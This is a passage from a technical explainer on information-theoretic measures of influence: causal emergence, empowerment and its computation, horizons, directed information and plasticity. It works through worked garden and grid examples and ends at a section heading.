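Hoel also tracks the score through successive mergers instead of reporting only the best level. For the original tortoise, the score is 0.406 with four places, 0.579 after merging two beds and 1 after merging all three, so the two steps raise it by 0.174 and 0.421. He defines emergent complexity as the entropy of the steps' shares of the total gain, which is higher when the gains are spread over many levels. Here it is 0.87 bits, out of a possible 1 bit for two steps. In his comparison of two eight-state systems, it was 2.07 bits for the one with intermediate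 structure and 1.67 bits for the one without.

The revision partly answers Aaronson. If the gardener keeps to her original lots, the tortoise's score still rises from 0.406 to 0.811. But both descriptions carry 0.811 bits, out of a possible 2 at the fine level and 1 at the coarse level, so merging makes the description more efficient without adding any bits. In *Consilience in Causation*, Renzo Comolatti and Hoel tested a range of other measures of causation under different intervention probabilities and found cases of causal emergence with every one. Causal emergence is therefore less dependent on the uniform intervention, though the measures don't necessarily agree on the best level.

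Dropping log₂ n makes the score less useful for measuring influence, because a perfect two-position switch and a perfect dial with 256 settings both score 1, although the switch conveys 1 bit and the dial 8. The revised method also follows only one path at a time, and finding the best path still requires searching the groupings.

### Merging states with different effects

Medical researchers once treated total cholesterol as a single cause of heart disease. Low-density and high-density cholesterol have different effects, so the result of raising the total depends on which kind rises. In *Causal Emergence*, Eberhardt and Lee (2022) argue that Hoel's method creates interventions that are ambiguous in the same way.

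Suppose the yard wall has a gap beside bed 3. From there, the tortoise has a one-in-five chance of ending up in the yard, while from beds 1 and 2 it has none. Otherwise it wanders as before. Merging the beds is still the best grouping, with effective information of 0.820 bits, compared with 0.701 bits for four separate places. The merged description gives a tortoise in the beds a one-in-fifteen chance of reaching the yard. That is wrong for every bed, and correct on average only if the gardener uses the three beds equally.

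Hoel's 2025 version includes a test that would reject this merger. It starts a random walker in every state, follows it for five steps at both levels, and discards any grouping whose predictions differ from those of the fine description. In the garden with the gap, beds 1 and 2 could still merge, but bed 3 would remain separate. The test removes the ambiguity, but few real systems have states that match exactly, so an investigator would have to decide how much difference to tolerate.

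Eberhardt and Lee also point out that the result can depend on whether the investigator merges states before or after changing the time step. Suppose the tortoise walks from bed 1 to bed 2, then to bed 3, where it stays. If it starts in the yard, it never leaves. Over one day, the effective information is 1.5 bits, and no grouping of states raises it. Over two days, the tortoise ends in bed 3 whichever bed it starts in, so the effective information is 0.811 bits, and merging the beds raises it to 1 bit. The best level of description therefore depends on how far ahead the investigator looks.

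The merged description has the better 2025 score in both cases. But over one day, merging discards half a bit of information about where the tortoise will be, which would matter to someone who wanted to find it.

### Wholes that predict what no part predicts

In *Reconciling emergences*, Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020) define emergence by whether a feature of the whole system carries information about the future that the system's parts do not carry separately. This definition does not require comparing a coarse table with a fine one.

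For example, each greenhouse in a large group has two vents. In half of the greenhouses the vents match, meaning that both are open or both are shut. Every night, the wind is equally likely to flip both vents or leave both alone, so today's position of either vent gives no information about tomorrow's. But the wind never changes whether the vents match, so knowing whether they match today gives 1 bit of information about whether they will match tomorrow, none of which is available from either vent alone.

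Rosas and colleagues call this causal decoupling, because the feature predicts its own future without predicting either part's. In downward causation, their other form of emergence, a feature of the whole predicts what will happen to particular parts. Effective information shows no emergence in the vents, because it is 1 bit both for the four joint positions and after sorting them into matching and not matching.

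One of their practical tests takes the information a feature gives about its own future and subtracts the information each part gives about that future. A positive result establishes emergence by their definition. A result of zero or below leaves the question open, because the test can subtract information shared by several parts more than once. The calculation is feasible for large systems. In a 2020 conference abstract, Mediano, Rosas and colleagues describe applying the approach to the Game of Life, a cellular automaton, and to brain recordings from macaques reaching for objects.

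Hoel objects that this approach relies on mutual information in observed data, so the result would fall from 1 bit to 0 if the vents happened to match in every greenhouse. Recorded variables can also be statistically dependent without one influencing the other, as with the gardener's hat and her drooping tomatoes. The approach of Rosas and colleagues is more usable for an investigator who has brain recordings but can't set the brain's state, but a positive result needs further evidence to establish influence.

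### A strong causal structure can have a short reach

Suppose each gate on the hillside copies the position of the gate above it one minute later, with the same one-in-ten chance of error. Each link contributes 0.531 bits of effective information, so the total for the handle and ten gates is 5.31 bits. With twenty gates it doubles to 10.62 bits, but the handle's capacity to influence the tenth gate is about 0.008 bits in both cases. Effective information adds up the influence along every link, and most of those links start at gates the gardener never touches.

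Like mutual information, the measure ignores distance, but it can help an investigator choose what to record. In the original garden, recording only "beds" or "yard" reduces the number of states from four to two and preserves the full 1 bit that the gardener can convey by placing the tortoise. In the garden with the gap, the same labels would not show whether the tortoise is in the one bed it can escape from. To find how far the gardener's influence extends, the investigator has to use only her actions as the input.

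## Computing empowerment

Empowerment treats the agent's actions alone as the input to a channel and what the agent later senses as the output. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, proposed it as a measure of control that would apply equally to a bacterium, a chimpanzee or a robot. One of their inspirations was the board game Othello, in which a player with more available moves is usually better off.

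### What the formula scores

Suppose an agent carries out n actions in a row, written aⁿ, and then reads its sensor once, getting s. The way the world works fixes p(s | aⁿ), the probability of each reading after each sequence. The n-step empowerment is the capacity of this channel:

E = max over p(aⁿ) of Σ p(aⁿ) p(s | aⁿ) log₂ [p(s | aⁿ) / p(s)].

The sum runs over all sequences and readings, and p(s) is the probability of reading s, averaged over the sequences. If every sequence leads to the same reading, E is zero.

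Like any capacity, E depends only on the starting state and how the world responds, not on the agent's habits. Salge and colleagues add that the action probabilities that achieve the maximum are only a step in the calculation. A robot built to seek empowerment calculates the empowerment of each state it could move to and heads for the state with the highest value, rather than acting on those probabilities.

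The formula also assumes that the agent chooses the whole sequence of actions in advance. An agent that sees the result of each action before choosing the next may be able to do more. Salge and colleagues cite an example in which such feedback raised empowerment, but most of the studies they review leave feedback out.

### Counting end states

In a deterministic world, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different sensor readings the agent can bring about, so computing it only requires running every action sequence and counting the different results.

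Klyubin and colleagues began with an agent on an infinite square grid. At each step it moves one cell in any of four directions or stays where it is, and its sensor shows its position. In n steps it can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells. For five steps that is 61 cells, so its five-step empowerment is log₂ 61 ≈ 5.93 bits. There are 3,125 five-step action sequences, but many of them end in the same cell.

They then put the agent in a walled ten-by-ten maze. Its five-step empowerment ranged from 3.46 bits in the most confined cells, where it could reach 11 cells, to 5.52 bits in the most open, where it could reach 46. When empowerment was calculated over ten steps, cells with high empowerment tended to have a short average distance to the rest of the maze. Salge and colleagues caution that a local calculation can substitute for a global property like this only if the world beyond the horizon resembles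 the world within it.

Empowerment depends on the number of reachable cells, not their distance. In the middle of a long corridor, an agent can reach 11 cells in five steps, the furthest of them five cells away. Near the centre of a closed room of four cells by four, it can reach all 16 cells, the furthest of them four cells away. The agent therefore has more empowerment in the room, 4 bits against 3.46, even though its reach is slightly shorter.

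### A box the agent cannot see

In another experiment, Klyubin and colleagues placed a box on the open grid and varied two things: whether the agent could push the box, and whether its sensor showed where the box was. These were the five-step values around the box, in bits:

| | Box fixed in place | Box that can be pushed |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor shows the agent's position only | 5.86 to 5.93 | 5.93 everywhere |
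| Sensor also shows the box's position | 5.86 to 5.93 | 5.93 to 7.79 |

A fixed box lowers empowerment slightly because it puts up to three of the 61 cells out of reach. Sensing the box makes no difference, since its position never changes. A pushable box slides out of the way, so an agent that senses only its own position has the same empowerment as on an empty grid. If the agent also senses the box, two routes to the same cell count as different outcomes when they leave the box in different places. An agent close to the box can reach up to about 221 combinations of agent and box position.

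The agent moves the pushable box just as far in both rows of the table, but the box adds to its empowerment in only one of them. Klyubin and colleagues intended this, because they count two results as different only if the agent perceives a difference. Their companion paper, *Empowerment: A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control*, gives the example of turning a page with the left hand or the right. The result is the same if the agent perceives only the page, but different if it also feels which hand moved.

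Measuring empowerment at the agent's sensor suits a robot that has to calculate its own empowerment, but it can badly understate the agent's reach. For example, the gardener's sensor empowerment leaves out her unnoticed rhododendron. An investigator can include it by measuring the state of the world instead of the agent's sensor. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) note in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* that early studies in effect did this by giving the agent a sensor that showed the whole state. They also note that measuring only part of the resulting state, such as the agent's location, focuses empowerment on that part.

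An investigator can therefore map reach by measuring one place at a time, as with the gates on the hillside, but should not add the values together. The gardener's capacity to influence the first two gates together is no higher than for the first alone, because the second gate only copies the first, with errors.

### The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm

Noise makes counting inadequate, because one action can have several results and different actions can share them. The gardener's faulty switch was easy to handle because it failed equally often in both positions, so an even mix was best. Most noisy channels lack that symmetry, and the usual way to find the best mix is the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm:

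1. Give every action (or sequence of actions) the same probability, p(a). Other starting values also work, but none may be zero, because the algorithm cannot raise a probability from zero.
2. Work out the overall probability of each result, p(s) = Σ p(a) p(s | a).
3. For each action, calculate d(a) = Σ p(s | a) log₂ [p(s | a) / p(s)], which measures how much the results of that action stand out from the average.
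4. Replace each p(a) with p(a) × 2^d(a) / z, where z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1.
5. Repeat from step 2 until Σ p(a) d(a), the current estimate of empowerment, stops changing.

Suppose the gardener has a garden tap with unreliable water pressure. If she leaves it shut, the bed stays dry. If she opens it, the bed gets wet half the time and stays dry the other half. With equal probabilities, the bed is dry with probability ¾ and wet with probability ¼, so

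d(shut) = log₂ (1 / ¾) = 0.415

d(open) = ½ log₂ (½ / ¾) + ½ log₂ (½ / ¼) = 0.208.

The estimate is the average of the two, 0.311 bits. Step 4 then multiplies the probability of "shut" by 2^0.415 = 1.333 and that of "open" by 2^0.208 = 1.155, giving 0.667 and 0.577. These add up to 1.244, so the new probabilities are 0.536 and 0.464. Further rounds continue in the same direction:

| Updates | p(open) | d(shut) | d(open) | Estimate in bits |
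|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.415 | 0.208 | 0.311 |
| 1 | 0.464 | 0.381 | 0.244 | 0.317 |
| 2 | 0.441 | 0.359 | 0.271 | 0.320 |
| 3 | 0.426 | 0.345 | 0.289 | 0.321 |
| Limit | 0.400 | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.322 |

The algorithm uses the unreliable action less often, and stops changing the mix once both actions have the same d. The true capacity lies between the estimate and the largest d, so the table also shows how large the error could be. After three updates, the capacity is between 0.321 and 0.345 bits.

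The maximisation gained only 0.011 bits here compared with giving all actions equal probability, as effective information does with states. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) shows that the difference can be much larger. Suppose an agent has 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. The agent can choose between two outcomes, so its empowerment is 1 bit, but equal probabilities give only 0.08 bits.

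The result also depends on how much the agent knows about the starting state. With the staircase lamp, the shed switch has a capacity of 1 bit for someone who knows the position of the house switch and zero for someone who doesn't. Partial knowledge gives a value between 0 and 1 bit.

### Sampling when there are too many sequences

The number of sequences grows exponentially with their length, so even counting their results soon becomes impractical. In a deterministic world, the investigator can try a random sample of sequences and count the different results. Because the sample can only miss results, the estimate approaches the true value from below. In their 2014 paper, Salge and colleagues tested cases with ten possible results, for which the true value is 3.32 bits. When all ten were equally likely, fifty samples were nearly always enough. When 91% of sequences led to one result and 1%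 to each of the others, their formula gives only about 2.2 bits after fifty samples.

This error is especially serious when measuring reach, because random sampling is likely to miss the most distant effects, which often require every action to be the right one. On the open grid, for example, only one of the 3,125 five-step sequences ends five cells due north. Someone who tried 1,000 sequences at random would miss that cell almost three times in four, but would easily find the nearby cells.

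### Continuous worlds need noise

Positions, speeds and forces vary continuously. If an agent could set a position and read it back with perfect precision, it could encode unlimited information in the decimal places, and its empowerment would be infinite. Real actions and sensors are never that precise, but a simulation may have no noise, so the investigator has to add some.

The amount of noise can determine the computed empowerment. Suppose a robot mower can move one metre left or one metre right, and its final position has a normally distributed error. If the standard deviation is 25 centimetres, the mower's empowerment is almost exactly 1 bit. It falls to about 0.49 bits when the standard deviation is one metre, and to about 0.007 bits when it is ten metres.

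A simple way to avoid continuous values is to sort them into bins, but the bin edges can create differences that don't exist in the world. Salge and colleagues' review gives the example of rounding positions to whole numbers. An agent that can move 0.2 in either direction seems to have a choice of results at 1.5, where it can end up in bin 1 or bin 2, but not at 1.0, where it always stays in bin 1. If the bins are so narrow that each contains only one or two samples, almost every action seems to have a distinct result, and the empowerment estimate is too high.

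Jung and colleagues avoid bins by describing the result of each action sequence as a bell curve. They draw random samples from each curve to estimate d(a) in the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm. They tried this on a simulated pendulum whose motor was too weak to lift it in one go. Five possible forces over three steps gave 125 sequences, and they drew 200 samples for each. An agent that always moved towards the state with the highest empowerment swung the pendulum back and forth until it was upright, then kept it there, without being given that goal.

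Random error can make this method's estimates too high or too low. On a simulated bicycle that started upright, the agent kept its balance when the bicycle was tipping to one side but fell when it was tipping equally fast to the other. The bicycle is symmetrical, so the two results should have matched. With more samples, the agent could balance in both cases. The method is also slow, because the computation in each round grows with the square of the number of sequences. Ten steps with five possible forces at each step would give nearly ten million sequences.

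A much faster method treats the effect of actions as linear over short distances and the noise as Gaussian. For one action and one sensor in matching units, the capacity is ½ log₂ (1 + P/N), where P is a limit on the average squared size of the action and N is the variance of the noise. Salge and colleagues warn that this method blurs abrupt changes, such as when an agent comes within reach of a box it can push. The choice of P can also change which of two states has more empowerment. The pendulum's empowerment was low when it hung straight down with a weak motor, but a stronger motor produced a new peak near that position, and an agent seeking high empowerment left the pendulum there.

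### Recovering the action from its result

High-dimensional readings, such as camera images, require another approach. Mutual information is symmetric, so instead of calculating how well the actions predict the result, researchers can train a neural network to work backwards. The network sees the state before and after and estimates which action came between them. If q(a | s, s′) is the probability it gives to the true action, and ω(a | s) is the probability with which the agent chose that action, then

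I(A; S′ | s) ≥ average of log₂ [q(a | s, s′) / ω(a | s)].

This is called a variational lower bound because the network's estimate replaces a distribution that is too hard to calculate. Training raises the bound by improving the network's estimates and adjusting the choice of actions. *Unsupervised Real-Time Control through Variational Empowerment* (Karl, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2017) expresses the bound's shortfall as the average Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the network's probabilities are from the correct ones.

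In the garden tap example, if she opens the tap and leaves it shut equally often, a wet bed means that she opened it, and a dry bed means there is a ⅔ probability that she left it shut. A network that had learned both facts would give the correct figure of 0.311 bits. A network that had learned only the first, and assigned equal probability to both actions when the bed was dry, would give 0.25 bits. A low figure can therefore mean that the agent has little influence or that the network is bad at detecting it.

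Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, compared their variational estimates of empowerment with exact Blahut-Arimoto values in environments of up to 400 states. Their network took images of 20 by 20 pixels as input, and its map of high and low empowerment matched the exact map. That was enough for their purpose, because an agent choosing where to go only needs to know which places have the highest empowerment. The match is weaker evidence for the estimated values in bits, because estimates that were too low by the same amount everywhere would produce the same map.

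Mohamed and Rezende's method needs no model of the world, whereas Karl and colleagues use a model and train the network and the choice of actions together through it. For sequences of several actions, their network predicts one action at a time from the starting state, the final state and the previous action. This keeps the problem manageable but can lose information held in combinations of earlier actions, which again lowers the estimate. *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (2020) describes a second lower bound, derived by expanding the mutual information in the opposite direction.

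These bounds are reliable only for the dynamics that supply the samples. If the effects of actions differ more in a learned model than in the real world, a valid lower bound on empowerment in the model can exceed the agent's real empowerment.

### What to report with the number

An empowerment value means little without the action set used to compute it. For a simulated gymnast swinging on a bar, Jung and colleagues added a ready-made "balance" action to the two basic ones, because the gymnast could not hold a handstand with the basic ones alone. The agent then reached a handstand by seeking empowerment, but partly because of the action they had added. The box experiment showed that the sensor set matters as much, so a report of an empowerment value should also specify whether the outcome of the agent's actions is defined as what the agent senses or as the state of the world.

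Using a noise model requires specifying the form and size of the noise. Jung and colleagues set their noise model by trial and error for each task, and say they had no principled way to choose it.

Finally, the investigator should say whether the probabilities come from the true dynamics or from a model. If the sluice has rusted shut and the gardener doesn't know it, she has 1 bit of influence over the valley according to her own model but none in reality. A model learned from data can also make empowerment too low, for example in unfamiliar states that it treats as noisy, or too high. Jung and colleagues predicted several steps ahead by carrying forward only their model's best guess at each step. This understates the uncertainty and so tends to make empowerment too high, though they judged the error negligible over three to five steps.

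Even exact dynamics can include features of the simulation that have nothing to do with the agent's world. In a simulated taxi task, Jung and colleagues found that empowerment rose near the passenger's destination. The rise was so large partly because delivering the passenger ended the round and returned the taxi to the centre of the grid, which counted as an extra place it could reach.

A bad choice often shows up as a map with the same value everywhere, and the value is a clue to the cause:

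- If it equals the logarithm of the number of action sequences, the calculation is treating every sequence as having its own result. The noise may be too small or the bins too narrow, or the sensor may be recording the actions themselves.
- If it equals the logarithm of the number of possible readings, the agent can produce every reading from anywhere. After a hundred steps in the maze, for example, every cell scores log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits, because the horizon is too long to distinguish between them.
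- If it is zero, the noise may be hiding all the agent's effects, or the sensor may be reading something the agent cannot change.

A flat empowerment map can be correct, or it can result from a sensor that misses something. The empty grid gives 5.93 bits in every cell, but so does the grid with a pushable box that the agent cannot sense. Because the two maps are identical, the investigator has to check the map against something known to be in the grid, and add the box to the sensor if the cells around it don't stand out.

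## Choosing the horizon for empowerment

The horizon, n, is the number of steps ahead at which the investigator measures the result of the agent's actions. When an empowerment map has the same value everywhere, the cause is often a horizon that is too long. Changing the horizon can enlarge, remove or reverse the difference in empowerment between two places, so an investigator can learn little from a value for one horizon about how far the agent's possible influence extends.

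### A corridor of nine cells

Suppose an agent in a corridor of nine cells can move left, move right or stay still at each step. Each action has a deterministic outcome, so the agent's n-step empowerment is the logarithm of the number of cells it can reach in n steps.

| Steps | Cells within reach of the centre | Cells within reach of an end | Centre's advantage in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.585 |
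| 2 | 5 | 3 | 0.737 |
| 4 | 9 | 5 | 0.848 |
| 6 | 9 | 7 | 0.363 |
| 8 | 9 | 9 | 0 |

An agent at the centre of the corridor can reach two more cells with each extra step, until it can reach all nine at four steps. An agent at an end can reach only one more cell with each extra step, so it needs eight steps to reach all nine. At horizons of eight steps or more, every cell has an empowerment of log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits.

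A very short horizon also hides differences. With one step, all seven inner cells have an empowerment of 1.585 bits, from the centre to the cell next to the end. Salge and colleagues point out that at this horizon, an agent locked in a small room with walls one step away has the same empowerment as one in an open field.

Changing the horizon can also reverse how two places rank by empowerment. In five steps, an agent can reach fewer cells in a long corridor than in a closed four-by-four room. In eight steps, it can reach 17 cells in the corridor but only 16 in the room.

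A robot can't use a flat empowerment map to decide where to go, but the map can still be a correct measure of reach, since an agent anywhere in the nine-cell corridor could be in any of its cells eight steps later. The useful information is then the horizon at which a cell's empowerment stops growing, which is four steps for the centre cell and eight for an end cell.

### The Tragedy of the Greek Gods

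Empowerment flattens because the capacity of any channel can't exceed the logarithm of its number of inputs or outputs, whichever is smaller. Eight steps in the corridor allow 6,561 action sequences but only nine sensor readings, so the number of readings sets the limit.

Sensing too much can also make empowerment the same everywhere. Salge and colleagues consider an agent that senses every action it has taken, as a language-model agent does when its transcript records them. Each action sequence then produces a different sensor reading, so every cell in the corridor has an empowerment of n × log₂ 3, or 12.7 bits at eight steps. The agent can still end up in only nine places, which accounts for 3.2 bits. The other 9.5 bits come from its record of its own moves, including those blocked by the end wall.

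Salge and colleagues call this problem the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods". An agent that knows everything and can do everything finds no state better than any other. The gods of the Trojan War had to act through human fighters, whose limited knowledge and power made some situations better than others. Salge and colleagues conclude that an agent's empowerment differs between states only if there are limits on what it can sense and do, but they leave open how to choose those limits.

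Long horizons also require far more computation. Salge and colleagues describe a shortcut by Anthony and others, who keep only the few n-step sequences that contribute most to empowerment, then repeat the search from where those sequences end. A little noise helps because it favours sequences whose results are far apart. In a deterministic world, this method gives a lower limit on empowerment, as random sampling does.

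### More actions or a longer wait

In n-step empowerment, a larger n means more actions and more time between the first action and the sensor reading. These two changes can have quite different effects.

Suppose the gardener sets a shutter open or shut on Monday evening and then leaves it alone. Each night the wind has a one-in-ten chance of moving it to the other position. After k nights, the chance that it is not in the position she chose is (1 − 0.8ᵏ)/2, because two moves by the wind cancel out. Her influence over the shutter is therefore 0.531 bits after one night, 0.320 after two, 0.079 after five and 0.008 after ten. The lag is the delay between the action and the reading, here counted in nights.

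If she sets the shutter again every evening, only the last setting matters, so her empowerment is 0.531 bits no matter how many evenings the calculation covers. Someone who saw only this figure might think her influence never fades.

In the corridor, by contrast, if the agent starts at the centre, makes one move and then stays put, its position always shows which move it made, so the influence of one action stays at 1.585 bits. With more actions, the influence rises to 3.17 bits.

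| Steps ahead | Corridor, acting at every step | Corridor, one action | Shutter, acting at every step | Shutter, one action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.585 | 1.585 | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| 2 | 2.322 | 1.585 | 0.531 | 0.320 |
| 5 | 3.170 | 1.585 | 0.531 | 0.079 |
| 10 | 3.170 | 1.585 | 0.531 | 0.008 |

To measure influence at a lag, the investigator has to decide what the agent does between its action and the measurement. Here we assume both agents do nothing in that time. If the gardener instead closed the shutter every Tuesday evening, her choice on Monday would make no difference by Wednesday.

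### A profile in time and space

An investigator can calculate the same kind of curve for each variable in the world. Together, the curves show where a single action has influence and for how long. This profile is built from the definitions of capacity and lag and is not an established measure.

The gates on the hillside provide an example. The gardener sets the handle at the top once, at minute 0. The handle is loose, and each minute it has a one-in-ten chance of slipping to the other position. Each gate copies the one above it a minute later, with a one-in-ten chance of error. Her influence in bits is:

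| | Minute 1 | Minute 2 | Minute 3 | Minute 4 | Minute 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handle | 0.531 | 0.320 | 0.198 | 0.125 | 0.079 |
| Gate 1 | 0.531 | 0.320 | 0.198 | 0.125 | 0.079 |
| Gate 2 | 0 | 0.320 | 0.198 | 0.125 | 0.079 |
| Gate 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.198 | 0.125 | 0.079 |
| Gate 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.079 |
| Gate 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.079 |

The zeros mark gates that her action has not reached yet. Each minute adds one more chance of error, either at the handle or on the way down, so the nonzero values in each column are equal. With a cut-off of 0.1 bits, her action reaches four gates down the hill and its effect lasts four minutes.

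An influence can last indefinitely without reaching farther. If the handle stayed where she put it, her influence on each gate would stop fading once it arrived. The fourth gate would remain at 0.125 bits until someone moved the handle, and the fifth would remain below the cut-off, so her action would still reach only four gates.

The profile can miss influence on a combination of variables because it measures influence on one variable at a time. Suppose a lever decides whether two greenhouse vents match, while the wind decides which way they point. The lever has 1 bit of influence on the pair but none on either vent alone. An investigator who suspects such a case has to add the combination to the profile as a separate variable.

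### Plans that react

So far, the agent has had to choose all its actions in advance, which engineers call an open-loop plan. In a closed-loop plan, the agent chooses each action after seeing the latest observation. In the corridor, an agent that knows its starting cell learns nothing more by looking, so it can reach the same final cells with either kind of plan.

They can differ completely when chance is involved. For example, the gardener has no influence over the staircase lamp when the position of the house switch is random and unknown to her. If she can look at the lamp before setting the shed switch, she has the full 1 bit of influence.

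Salge and colleagues expected feedback to make little difference in most cases. Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016), in *Variational Intrinsic Control*, built an environment in which feedback matters a great deal. An open square of cells, coloured like a chessboard, adjoins a narrow corridor. On one colour only left and right are safe moves, and on the other only up and down. Any other action sends the agent to a corner of the corridor, where it has only a small chance of escaping at each step. Safe moves sometimes fail too, so an agent following a fixed plan soon loses track of which colour it is on.

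Gregor and colleagues calculated exact empowerment for fixed plans of one to six actions. It was low throughout the square and fell as the plans grew longer, because a longer plan gives the agent more chances to make a fatal move. An agent seeking high empowerment by this measure would stay in the corridor. An agent that looks before each move can cross the square safely, and they write that its empowerment grows "quadratically" with the length of the plan. The number of cells within reach in an open square does grow quadratically, but empowerment measured in bits would grow logarithmically.

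They plotted the decline for fixed plans but not the growth for reactive ones. They did train an agent to use reactive plans, and it learned to travel to different parts of the square.

In a second experiment, the agent moved around ordinary grids and the environment pushed it in a random direction after each step. Gregor and colleagues expressed empowerment as the approximate number of different states the agent could reliably reach:

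| Grid | Actions in the plan | Fixed plans | Reactive plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, 10 by 10 | 10 | 3.7 | 12.6 |
| Open, 10 by 10 | 20 | 4.1 | 15.1 |
| Four rooms, 25 by 25 | 25 | 4.7 | 45.9 |

Here the values for fixed plans rose slightly with length, so the fall in the first experiment was caused by the traps and is not a general rule. The figures are estimates from trained networks, and some of the gap could reflect how well each network learned. But the nearly tenfold gap in the four rooms is strong evidence that fixed plans can badly understate the reach of an agent that can see where it is going.

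### Directed information

Once an agent reacts to what it sees, the mutual information between its actions and its observations no longer measures its influence. Suppose each day has an independent 50% chance of rain, and the gardener wears boots exactly when it rained the day before. Over ten days, her last nine choices copy the weather of the first nine days, so the boots and the rain share 9 bits of mutual information even though she has no influence on the rain.

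Directed information, which James Massey introduced in 1990, counts only what flows one way. For actions A₁ to Aₙ and observations O₁ to Oₙ, with each action coming just before the observation of the same number,

I(A₁…Aₙ → O₁…Oₙ) = Σ I(A₁…Aᵢ ; Oᵢ | O₁…Oᵢ₋₁),

where the sum runs over i from 1 to n. Each term is the number of bits that the actions so far add about the latest observation, for someone who already knows the earlier observations. The boots add nothing about the day's rain, so every term is zero. In the other direction, from rain to boots, the total is 9 bits. The two directions always add up to the mutual information.

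Capdepuy defined empowerment for agents that react to what they observe as the largest directed information from actions to observations over all the policies available to the agent. This definition also differs from n-step empowerment in that it includes every observation along the way, not only the last. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) starts from Capdepuy's definition.

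Abel and colleagues extend the definition so that the investigator can choose separate periods for actions and observations, such as an action on Monday and an observation on Wednesday. This gives a different answer from calculating influence at a lag. If the gardener checks her shutter every morning, the directed information from her Monday setting to Wednesday's position is zero, whereas the capacity between them is 0.320 bits. Directed information leaves out whatever earlier observations have supplied, and Tuesday's position already contains everything the setting could reveal about Wednesday's. Leaving this out prevents double counting when adding up influence over a week, but it would remove most of what a profile of reach is supposed to show.

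### Control over the route

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, object to n-step empowerment on two grounds. One is that it may never settle on a value as the horizon grows. In their example, the value depends on whether n is odd or even. The same happens if a gardener wheels a barrow from the shed to either the front or the back garden one day and has to bring it back the next. The barrow's position then gives her 1 bit of empowerment after any odd number of days and none after any even number, however long the horizon.

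Their other objection is that two states can have equal empowerment at every horizon even though one gives more control over what happens on the way. Suppose the gardener walks through either the orchard or the meadow and ends at either the shed or the greenhouse, where she stays. In one garden, the orchard path leads only to the shed and the meadow path only to the greenhouse. In another, each path leads to both. In both gardens, she can be in either of two places after each step, so she has 1 bit of empowerment at every horizon. But she has a choice of two routes in the first garden and four in the second. Only in the second could she pick apples in the orchard and then fetch a plant from the greenhouse.

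Turner and colleagues suggest fixing this by measuring the capacity from the agent's actions to the whole path of states. This gives 1 bit in the first garden and 2 bits in the second. Directed information gives the same values here if she observes where she is at each step. Turner and colleagues prefer a different measure, POWER, which averages how well the agent could do over many possible goals.

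Empowerment measured over the whole path can be high even when an agent's reach is small, because it counts repeated control of the same thing. If the gardener can switch a lamp on or off every minute, she has 60 bits of empowerment over an hour, though she has influenced only one lamp. The path measure shows how much she can do along the way but not how long any of it lasts, which can be read from the lag curve.

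### Adding the horizons together

Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, avoid choosing a single horizon by adding many together, with less weight on the longer ones. Their discounted empowerment is

E₁ + λE₂ + λ²E₃ + …,

where Eₙ is n-step empowerment and λ is a discount factor of at most 1. They set λ to 0.95. In the nine-cell corridor, this gives the centre a lasting advantage of 3.62 over an end, because the differences at short horizons remain in the sum after the long horizons have become equal.

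Schneider and colleagues tested the measure by training agents to seek high empowerment in a small maze-like grid, then training them to reach a goal. With REINFORCE, a simple learning algorithm, these agents learned to reach their goals faster than agents without the earlier training. Very short and very long horizons reduced the benefit. At 32 steps, empowerment was nearly the same across the grid, while discounted empowerment still varied from place to place. Discounted empowerment worked well without any tuning of the horizon, and the exact value of λ hardly mattered.

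After preparation, agents trained with DQN learned faster and finished with better results, but those trained with PPO, a more advanced method, showed no clear improvement. Schneider and colleagues ran all the experiments in small grids, and for the version with random movement they used five-step empowerment instead of the discounted sum. The evidence therefore supports discounting as a convenient way to train some agents in deterministic grids.

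The sum of empowerment over horizons is not a good measure of reach, because it counts the same nine cells again at every horizon. Over the first 32 horizons, the centre of the corridor scores 48.4 and an end scores 44.8, although the agent's final position can never carry more than 3.17 bits. An agent with strong influence for a short time can also have the same sum as one with weak influence for a long time, so the sum does not show how far an agent's influence extends.

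### Plasticity

A reactive agent can use its observations to gain influence only if they affect its actions. Abel and colleagues call the extent of this effect plasticity. They define it as the directed information from an agent's observations to its actions, maximised over a chosen set of environments. For a single agent in a single environment, the agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment over the agent.

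Abel and colleagues prove that, for a given agent in a given environment, plasticity and empowerment over the same periods add up to no more than the information that the actions or the observations can hold, whichever is less. A high value of one therefore limits the other. They illustrate this with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the room at one end, the lever does nothing and the light changes at random, so the mouse can get a lot of information from the light but has no influence over it. In the room at the other end, the mouse controls the light completely and can learn nothing from it. In the rooms between, the mouse has some influence over the light and can learn something from it.

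The staircase lamp illustrates the trade-off. The shed switch starts down, and the gardener looks at the lamp before deciding whether to flip the switch. If she always wants the lamp lit, what she sees determines what she does, so her plasticity is 1 bit. The lamp always ends up lit, so the directed information from her action to the lamp is zero. If she instead tosses a coin to decide whether she wants light or darkness, the directed information from her action to the lamp is 1 bit. She is then equally likely to flip the switch or leave it, whatever she saw, so her plasticity is zero.

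The gardener has the same switch in both cases and could do the same things with it. The trade-off therefore affects the influence an agent exercises under a particular policy, but not its capacity for influence. The problem with the well-watered flower bed also recurs here, because a gardener who reliably keeps the lamp lit appears to have no effect on it.

Abel and colleagues note that the limit applies only when both quantities cover the same periods, so an agent can alternate between learning and acting. A value averaged over a year would hide that alternation.

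### Reporting a curve

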